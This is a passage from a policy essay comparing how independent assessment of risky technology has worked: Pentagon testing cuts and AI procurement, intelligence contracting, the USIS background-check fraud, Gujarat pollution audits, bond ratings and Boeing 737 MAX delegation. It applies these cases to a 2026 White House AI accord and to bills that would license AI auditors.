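Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also authorised the director to hire FFRDCs to help plan tests, analyse data and draft reports. A new director, Amy Henninger, took office on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. By May the office still hadn't delivered a report Congress had demanded on the effects of the cuts.

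Then, on 30 July, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. A Pentagon official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools on the reports to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a real concern, but the reports were unclassified and anyone had had years to download them. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress, and POGO points to another statute that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. In mid-August, POGO found that the files were still on the website for anyone who knew the addresses, and it published copies.

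The 1983 law had protected the director's right to speak much better than the director's budget. The 2025 order left all of the director's legal powers in place. The director could still approve test plans, demand records and report to Congress, but had far fewer people to read the plans and records.

### Testing the AI that the Pentagon buys

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

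The law on operational testing doesn't automatically cover these purchases. Its strictest requirements apply to major defence programmes, and a $200 million contract falls below the usual spending threshold. The director could still designate such a purchase as a major programme. The director's December 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems would also cover a model built into a weapon already on the oversight list. But an assistant that drafts memos or summarises intelligence can be adopted across the whole department without meeting either condition.

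Much of the testing therefore falls to the developers, the military units that adopt the models, and CDAO, which is also responsible for getting AI into use. CDAO has hired outsiders to help. In one exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested language models for military medicine and reported over 800 potential weaknesses and biases. In 2024 CDAO chose the company Scale AI to develop a test framework for large language models. Scale has also sold training data to leading AI developers, and in March 2025 it won a Pentagon contract to build AI agents for military planning. The 1989 limits were written to cover this type of overlap in a weapons programme, though the overlap doesn't mean that Scale's framework is biased.

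Congress has started to fill the gap. The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). One provision requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop common standards for assessing AI models. This should make testing more consistent, but not much more independent, because the act puts CDAO in charge of the team.

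Short deadlines also make independent testing harder. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the newest models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release, and it set up a board that could waive requirements not written into law. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and some red-teaming, but probably not for a field trial with typical military users. By statute, weapons cannot go into full production until Congress has the testers' report. For a purchased AI model, however, the officials who must meet the deadline can also decide how much testing is enough.

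## What happened when intelligence analysis went to contractors?

Intelligence analysis resembles AI risk assessment more closely than weapons testing does. An analyst estimates what someone could do and how likely they are to do it, using incomplete and often secret evidence, and may never learn whether the estimate was right. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, US agencies brought in thousands of contractors to do this work alongside their own officials.

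### Why the agencies ran short of staff

US intelligence agencies shrank during the 1990s, as the Cold War had ended and the Clinton administration wanted a smaller federal workforce. Ronald Sanders, former personnel chief at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, estimated that some lost as much as 40% of their capability (cited in Van Puyvelde, *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism*). The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015) reports that the agencies also faced limits on hiring and were encouraged to outsource.

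It takes years to train an experienced analyst, and after the September 11 attacks the intelligence agencies did not want to wait. Sanders said in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Conference Call with Dr. Ronald Sanders* (2008) that contractors had served as something like a military reserve. Many had worked for the same agencies before, so they could start quickly.

Staffing rules also encouraged agencies to use contractors. A retired officer who returned as an employee lost pay equal to their pension and counted towards the limit Congress set on posts. Neither rule applied to officers who returned as independent contractors. A 2004 law let agencies waive the pay penalty, but rehired retirees still counted towards the limit until about 2008. Some counterterrorism money also came from one-year emergency budgets, and agencies were reluctant to hire permanent staff with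 funding that might not be renewed. An agency might therefore have hired a contractor as an analyst in 2005 for their rare skills, or because it had run out of posts for employees.

### What core contractors did

ODNI uses the term "core contract personnel" for contractors who directly support intelligence missions, not those who build satellites, serve food or guard buildings. For several years, its definition described them as "functionally indistinguishable" from the government staff they worked with. In fiscal 2007, 73% of them worked on government premises. By Sanders's count, 27% supported collection and operations, 22% ran computer systems, 19% worked in analysis and production, and 19% did administrative work.

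Sanders told reporters that no contractor did inherently governmental work, but conceded that the official definition was very narrow and that most people would probably count analysis as such work. Two years earlier, ODNI had acknowledged in its staffing plan that some contractors' work might be "borderline". The White House budget office asked for a study of the question, but the Congressional Research Service couldn't establish whether ODNI finished it.

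By 2008, while the legal question was still open, CIA director Michael Hayden was moving contractors out of analysis and collection, either into support jobs or out of the agency, because the CIA had rebuilt its own staff.

### Four figures that measure different things

People who argue about intelligence contracting tend to quote one of four figures.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
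| 70% | 2006 or 2007 | Share of the intelligence budget spent on contracts of every kind |
| 27% | Fiscal 2007 | Core contractors as a share of the workforce, in full-time equivalents |
| $207,000 against $125,000 | 2008 | Average annual cost of a core contractor and of a civilian official |
| 265,000 of 854,000 | 2010 | Contractors among all holders of top-secret clearances |

The 70% figure comes from a slide presentation attributed to ODNI's senior procurement official. Sanders said the figure included rent, electricity and computers, and that nobody thinks of paying an electricity bill as outsourcing. We can therefore learn very little from it about who did the analysis.

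The 27% is a share of people, not of money, and it counts contractors as a share of officials and contractors together. ODNI put the number of military and civilian officials at around 100,000. If they were the other 73%, the total was about 137,000 people, including about 37,000 core contractors. Several reporters on the call took 27% of the 100,000 officials instead and got 27,000 contractors. If 19% of the core contractors worked in analysis and production, that was roughly 7,000 people. Sanders didn't say how many officials did the same work, so we can't calculate what share of analysts were contractors. The count also left out contractors paid from the separate military intelligence budget.

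A contractor cost about 66% more than an official. The figure for officials includes pensions and health care in retirement, while the figure for contractors covers only direct labour, not overheads, so it may understate what the agencies paid. But neither figure adjusts for experience, and a retired officer hired as a contractor is usually more senior than the agency's average employee. The agency can also let that person go after a year. Only about 10% of core contractors were hired because an agency thought they were more cost-effective.

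The last figure comes from *Top Secret America*, an investigation that Dana Priest and William Arkin published in the Washington Post in July 2010. They estimated that 854,000 people held top-secret clearances and that 265,000 of them were contractors. The contractors' share, 31%, is close to Sanders's 27%, but this is mostly coincidence, because many people need a clearance to build weapons or maintain secure computers and do no intelligence analysis.

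### GAO checks the inventory

Sanders's figures came from an annual inventory that ODNI started in 2006 because Congress suspected the agencies didn't know how many contractors they had. GAO's *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014) examined how well the inventory worked at eight civilian agencies and offices, including the CIA, the FBI and ODNI itself. The report didn't cover the NSA or the other military agencies.

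GAO planned to check five years of data but had to drop 2007 to 2009, partly because some officials couldn't find what they had submitted. For 2010 and 2011, it randomly selected 287 records, covering 222 contracts or purchase orders, and compared them with the paperwork. ODNI and the agencies had withheld some sensitive contracts, so the results can't be generalized to the agencies as a whole.

Four of the five types of data that GAO checked were too unreliable to use. The reported cost was wrong by more than 10% in about a fifth of the records. For 37% of the records, the agencies couldn't document how they had counted the contractors. Agencies also used different counting methods. One reported 16 full-time staff on a contract where another agency's method would have given 27.

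The stated reasons for hiring contractors were no better supported. ODNI had told Congress that 57% of core contractors in fiscal 2011 provided unique expertise, almost the same share as Sanders had reported for 2007. GAO reviewed 102 records that gave this reason and, for 81 of them, found no evidence for it in the contract documents. Some of these contracts were for running workshops or preparing financial statements. The most common justification for hiring contractors was therefore largely unsupported by the contract documents, though the contractors may still have had rare skills. DSIT's claims that only one supplier could do a job have a similar weakness, because a buyer can make them without showing what alternatives it looked for.

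ODNI told Congress that the number of core contractors at the civilian agencies had fallen by about 30% between 2009 and 2011. GAO concluded that a significant part of the fall came from new definitions and better data systems. One agency, for example, had stopped counting its IT help desk contractors.

The breakdown by function may be misleading too. GAO found that the figures ODNI gave Congress on contractors' functions showed which part of the budget had paid for them rather than what work they did, so a contract listed under collection and operations could include administration or IT. Sanders's breakdown for 2007 uses what look like the same budget headings, so the estimate of 7,000 people in analysis could be much too high or much too low.

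GAO also worried about how close contractors were to government decisions. It warned that some of core contractors' work, including analysis, could affect how officials steered important parts of US intelligence. The procurement office's 2011 policy letter required agencies to give such work special attention, but only the Departments of Homeland Security and State had rules that generally met its requirements. GAO said most of the agencies weren't in a position to know where contractors were most likely to take decisions that belonged to officials, though it didn't report that any contractor had done so.

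### USIS and the 665,000 files

The best-documented failure from this period involves security clearances. Vetting an employee differs from analysing a foreign threat, but the work is divided in much the same way. A contractor gathers evidence about the risk someone poses, and an official who hasn't observed that work decides what to do about the risk.

The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) arranged most of these background checks. In 1996 it turned its own investigations office into a private company, US Investigations Services (USIS). Employees owned the company at first, but the private equity firm Providence bought it in 2007 for $1.5 billion. By 2014 contractors did 70% of federal background investigations, and USIS did almost half of the contractors' share.

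According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014), a file was supposed to go through these steps:

1. USIS investigators interviewed people, checked records and wrote one or more reports on the applicant.
2. A USIS reviewer read every report and sent back any that fell short.
3. The reviewer marked each acceptable report "Review Complete" in OPM's computer system.
4. Once every report in a file had that mark, the system released the file to OPM, which then owed USIS most of the fee.

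OPM paid between $95 and $2,500 per file, depending on the type of investigation. According to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014), the first payment was 90% of the fee, and the other 10% was due when OPM closed the case. In one case, USIS released a file on an Interior Department employee on about 5 March 2009, and OPM paid $999.21 for it around the next day.

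A careful review took USIS staff time and delayed the payment, and OPM paid the same fee whether or not anyone had read the reports. The Justice Department alleged that USIS therefore began to skip reviews, a practice its staff called "dumping" or "flushing". Employees used a program called Blue Zone to mark large batches of reports as reviewed. They ranked reports from 1 to 6 by risk and dumped the simplest first, then riskier ones if they were still short of the company's revenue target. On the last day of April 2010, one employee wrote to his managers, "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish." Dumping increased at the end of each month, quarter and year.

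The complaint counted at least 665,000 such files between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40% of all the investigations USIS did in that time. This number is easy to misread. It counts files in which at least one report had missed its quality review, and not people whom USIS had failed to investigate. (The whistleblower's own complaint did allege that USIS had released some cases without investigating them at all.)

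Managers had personal reasons to meet the targets. At least 75% of senior executives' bonuses depended on revenue and earnings, according to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff. OPM also paid the company annual bonuses for timeliness, quality and management, totaling $11.7 million for fiscal 2008 to 2010. The House staff's total of $16 million includes another $4.3 million for 2011. The quality bonus should have discouraged dumping, but OPM judged quality partly by how many files it had to send back, and USIS managers told staff not to log returned files as deficient if the employee who did most of the dumping had released them.

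### How it came out

In April 2011, OPM analysed one week of data from that February and found that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports, an average of nearly 3,300 each. The system's records showed that nobody at USIS had opened many of the reports marked as reviewed. When OPM asked for an explanation, USIS replied that it reviewed every report and blamed software problems.

OPM had the right evidence but didn't act on it forcefully enough. The alleged dumping continued for another 17 months. In December 2011, a new five-year contract with USIS, worth up to $2.46 billion, took effect for the same kind of work.

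The case depended on an insider, Blake Percival, who ran fieldwork services at USIS. He said the company fired him in June 2011 for refusing to dump files. He sued the next month under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The suit stayed sealed until October 2013, and the government filed its own complaint in January 2014.

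OPM had also handed USIS part of its second check, a final review before a file went to the agency that had requested it. Federal staff reviewed some files, and a USIS team reviewed others under a separate support contract, including files that USIS itself had investigated. The Justice Department alleged that staff on the main contract used information from the support contract to work out which types of file federal reviewers would check, and avoided dumping those. In February 2014 OPM's director announced that only federal employees would do final reviews from then on.

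By then USIS was also notorious for having carried out the background check on Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. The House staff didn't show that USIS had dumped his file, and they partly blamed Seattle's police, who had a reputation for not answering investigators' requests.

USIS and its parent company, Altegrity, went bankrupt in February 2015 and settled that August. According to the Justice Department, they gave up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. The government had sought more than $1 billion. The companies paid the government nothing and admitted no guilt, as Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015) reported. No court ruled on the allegations, although the emails quoted in the complaint are hard to explain away. The settlement was about $45 for each of the 665,000 files, less than half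 of what OPM paid for the cheapest type of investigation.

Privatisation doesn't explain all of this. In 1999 GAO reviewed 530 investigations that the Defense Department ran and found that the vast majority didn't meet federal standards. Half of them took 204 days or more, and 600,000 people were waiting for a reinvestigation. Congress responded in 2004 with tighter deadlines, so the pressure for speed came from the government as well as from the company's owners. The contract added a direct payment for each file that looked finished.

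A fixed price per AI evaluation creates a similar temptation, but OPM could at least see from its own records whether anyone had opened a report. To check AI evaluations in the same way, officials would need full logs of what the testers tried, and someone with the time and authority to act on them.

### Do contractors produce worse analysis?

USIS skipped a checking step that its contract specified. The dispute over contracted intelligence analysis is about whether a contractor's judgement is as good as an official's, which is harder to observe than a skipped step.

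The case for contractors rests mainly on flexibility and expertise. Glenn Voelz, a US Army intelligence officer, wrote *Managing the Private Spies* (2006) about how agencies could use commercial help and supervise it properly. An agency that suddenly needs someone who knows a particular region or language can hire that person for a year, whereas it may be unable to recruit them permanently at any salary it is allowed to offer. Many contractors had also been government analysts, and their skills probably didn't decline when they changed employer.

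Critics are more concerned about incentives. The journalist Tim Shorrock argued in *Spies for Hire* (2008) that outsourcing had given companies a large financial stake in intelligence. A firm whose income depends on a threat has some reason to keep reporting that it is serious. Officials can have the same bias, since agencies also get bigger budgets when threats look serious. In 2014 the researcher Morten Hansen considered whether core contractors' motives and interests differ from those of officials. The difference may be smaller for a salaried analyst than for a firm that wants its contract renewed.

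Critics also accuse firms of poaching staff. They say the government trains an analyst, a company hires that analyst at higher pay, and the agency then pays the company $207,000 a year for the same person's work. Sanders said that agencies were "not hemorrhaging talent" to contractors and that he had recently hired two contractors into government himself. He was not a neutral witness, and he gave no figures for how many people moved in either direction.

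Chesterman (2009), in *'We Can't Spy … If We Can't Buy!'*, was more concerned with accountability than with the quality of analysis. He pointed to secrecy, the different incentives of private employees, and uncertainty about which tasks a government may delegate. His article covers interrogation as well as analysis, and contractors' part in interrogation later led to years of litigation over Abu Ghraib. Some critics go further and suggest that officials used contractors to escape oversight. Van Puyvelde thinks this may have happened in particular cases but doesn't explain the overall growth of contracting.

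Very little direct evidence shows whether contractors or officials produce better analysis. GAO checked headcounts, costs and policies, not whether the analysis was right, and the scholarly arguments are mostly about incentives. A fair test would give the same questions to comparable contractors and officials, hide who wrote which answer, and score the answers against what later happened. No public study appears to have done this. The best-known contest between insiders and outsiders, the CIA's 1976 experiment with an outside team, doesn't settle the question because the outsiders were picked for their views.

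Even someone with full access would find it difficult to test whether contractors analyze intelligence as well as officials do. Most core contractors worked in the same offices as officials and contributed to the same reports, so there may be no separate body of contractors' work to evaluate. Arguments that contractors are worse analysts, or just as good, therefore rest mainly on theory and anecdote.

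### What changed afterwards

To get better information, Congress has required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) since 2011 to give the intelligence committees an annual estimate of how many core contractors each agency uses and what they cost. A later law added a requirement to describe what contractors do when they work as collectors or analysts. In fiscal 2014, ODNI changed its contractor inventory so that agencies list up to three functions per contract and say whether the work is critical or close to inherently governmental. In 2015 it committed to checking at least two agencies' submissions a year.

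GAO had recommended that each agency work out the right mix of officials and contractors for each function, but in August 2015 ODNI deleted the section on workforce planning from its directive. GAO eventually closed five of its ten recommendations as not implemented, including those asking the CIA, ODNI, the Treasury and the Energy Department for full guidance on contractors who work close to government decisions. The Justice Department issued its guidance in 2019, five years after GAO's review. That year, the Defense Department also took over responsibility for most background checks from OPM.

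There seems to be no public count of core contractors for 2025 or 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies rely on them more or less than they did in 2007. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that ODNI would shrink by more than 40%. ODNI compiles the inventory, and in 2013 its officials told GAO that they lacked the staff to check agencies' figures thoroughly.

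## Does it matter who pays the assessor?

The people USIS vetted didn't choose or pay the company, so they couldn't reward it for a favourable report. The government paid, and by its own account it still got hundreds of thousands of files containing reports that nobody had reviewed. When the company under assessment picks and pays the assessor, the assessor may also shade its findings to keep the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

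### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The court had considered conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports.

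These safeguards didn't work. Auditors and factories told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants that admitted paying anything reported an average of 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

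Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the terms for a random half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. For two years, the reformed group had:

- a randomly assigned auditor, whom the plant had to use
- a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which came from a central pool and not from the plant
- back-checks, in which staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks
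- in the second year only, pay that depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half

Towards the end they also sent back-checkers to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The approximate results, across eight pollutants, were:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
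| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Auditors under the old system also tried not to look suspicious. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. In back-checks, only 19% of readings were in that band and 59% were above the limit. The reform didn't end this entirely, as 39% of auditors' particle readings in the reformed group were still in the band, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

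Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked on the reformed terms. So the reform didn't simply attract more honest auditors, and hiring reputable people may not solve the problem for a government.

The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

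The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by under 50%. Accurate reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour when its operators had reason to fear the regulator's response.

### Which part of the reform worked?

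Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package because they had too few plants to randomise each part separately, but they have weaker evidence on two of the parts. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently faced a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised someone might check those plants too.

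Unfortunately, the experiment offers no such evidence for random assignment or central payment alone, the parts that most resemble a state hiring its own assessors. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, auditors have a reason to invent them, whoever pays.

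It is unclear how far the experiment applies to AI. An inspector can repeat a smokestack reading with the same instrument a few days later and compare it with a numerical legal limit. Threat models and weeks-long efforts to draw out a model's abilities can't be repeated that way, and they have no numerical legal limit to meet. The audit market was also different, with dozens of small firms competing for hundreds of factories. Duflo and colleagues thought that a few large auditors might guard their reputations more carefully, although they noted that this hadn't kept reporting reliable in the United States. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of letting companies hire their own auditors than about how well the same reforms would work for AI.

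### Factory conditions and bond ratings

Large brands commission audits of their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

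These findings are weaker than those from Gujarat because nobody assigned payment at random or repeated the audits. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run. But the results on familiarity and training are a useful warning for governments, since a state that pays for assessments can still send the same undertrained people back every year.

Credit ratings provide something closer to an experiment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit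 quality.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, so this doesn't prove that the investor-paid ratings were closer to the truth. But the link to fees is hard to explain unless fees influenced the ratings. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, Strobl and Xia also found that the gap between an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is worrying for AI because there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could cost a specialist assessor a large part of its income.

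### The Boeing 737 MAX

In Gujarat the state relied on a firm the factory hired. American aviation regulation goes further by relying on the manufacturer's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. For decades it has let selected manufacturer employees approve some of the work on its behalf.

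Under the version of this system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose, paid and managed the employees, and the FAA supervised their unit. The FAA decided which approvals to keep for itself. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen.

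The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered it before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions reported in 2019 that the FAA hadn't fully understood how MCAS worked, partly because the information was scattered across Boeing's documents. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the employees in this role who replied said they had perceived such pressure. The House transportation committee called this problem "conflicted representation" in its September 2020 report. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result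 catastrophic. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

Delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and those pilots weren't doing the FAA's work at the time. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so keeping a decision inside government didn't always protect it from Boeing's influence.

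Delegation had serious defenders even after the crashes. An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep using it. American airlines had just had an exceptionally safe decade, which supported the committee's view. The FAA also probably could not have hired enough engineers to replace Boeing's, at least quickly.

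The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, kept delegation but put more controls around it:

- The FAA must approve each person who acts for it at a large manufacturer and assign its own advisers to work with them.
- Managers who interfere with these employees can face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input.
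- The FAA can't delegate certain new or unusual safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

Boeing still pays its employees' salaries. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but still possible through decisions about pay and layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing the job in the others. If Boeing and the FAA find very different numbers of faults, the FAA will know that something is wrong.

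### Auditors under the White House accord

The FAA could refuse to certify a plane and take back any approval it had delegated. The US government has no comparable power over the auditors who are about to start work at AI companies.

Those auditors come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House listed as SpaceX by December). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

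1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
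4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

The third layer is narrower than a risk assessment. An auditor could truthfully report that a company runs every test it planned and staff follow up on every alarm, even if the tests are too weak to reveal what the model can do. The auditor also reports to the company's board. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers requires anyone to send the report to the government or publish it.

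On 3 December the administration and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December the companies will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, according to Stan. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job more broadly, as helping "to monitor model safety", but doesn't explain what that involves.

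Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will apply, and those standards are the company's own. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and it carries no penalties because it creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

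Audit firms were among those who objected. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and have their work reviewed by outsiders for quality, with accreditation where appropriate.

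Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would benefit if clients had to buy them. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also called for rules, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argued that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. His argument is self-interested too, but the prices in Gujarat lend it some support.

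The bigger weakness in Desai's proposals is that they let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat already required its auditors to qualify, recertify and rotate, and could strike them off, but they still falsely cleared 29% of readings. Accreditation might work better for firms with a global reputation to protect, but it would still be a mistake to treat it as a substitute for changing who hires the auditor.

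There is still a reasonable case for the accord. Without it, there would probably have been no external audits in late 2026, because Congress had passed no law requiring them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment can bring in expertise a company lacks and reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review. An auditor working on site may also notice things that no outsider would know to ask about. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. It also reports that the administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, a year of voluntary audits would show lawmakers what auditors can realistically check.

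Public confidence in audits is valuable only if the audits are reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A favourable report from a firm described as independent could make officials less inclined to run their own tests, in which case a weak audit might leave the public worse off than no audit.

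### Bills on independent verification

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, would have the state license auditors called "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An IVO would check whether a frontier developer complied with the act's transparency and audit rules, and whether the developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would analyse the IVOs' reports, so officials would see them, which the accord doesn't guarantee.

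The draft would have these organisations judge whether precautions are adequate, meaning that they ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through one of several listed routes. An auditor can estimate how likely a model is to help with an attack, but weighing that risk against the model's benefits to medicine or the economy is a political decision, and it is hard to see why a private firm should make it. The federal rule on inherently governmental functions probably wouldn't prevent this, since the auditor wouldn't be the government's contractor.

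Unlike the accord, licensing does let the state put a bad auditor out of business. The regulator in Gujarat also had that power, but it made little difference until someone began repeating the auditors' measurements, because a regulator can't easily punish false reports it hasn't detected.

The June text was a discussion draft without a bill number. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Trahan had since sponsored a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (published by the news site Transformer, December 2026), the bill would create a federal regulator for frontier AI but set no binding federal safety standards. It had not become law as of 4 December.

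California has considered both licensing auditors and requiring audits directly. Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. In its original form, it offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. The bill didn't pass that year.

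Senate Bill 53, which did pass in 2025, is less strict. An earlier version would have required large developers to commission yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. Developers must instead publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. California is still working out how to apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect its choices to influence AI policy well beyond the state.

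### What changes when the state pays

These arrangements differ in more than the source of the money:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who repeats the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Nobody, as a rule |
| Gujarat, reformed | Random draw | A central pool | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Boeing before the 2020 law | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | The FAA, where it chose to |
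| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody named |
| A typical AISI contract | The ministry | The ministry | Nobody named in the award notice |

When a government hires the assessor, the developer cannot choose a lenient one or threaten to take its business elsewhere, and assessors no longer compete for the contract by pleasing the company they are judging. The studies of factories and bond ratings suggest this is a real gain, and it is the best argument for the contracts that Britain, the United States and the EU have signed.

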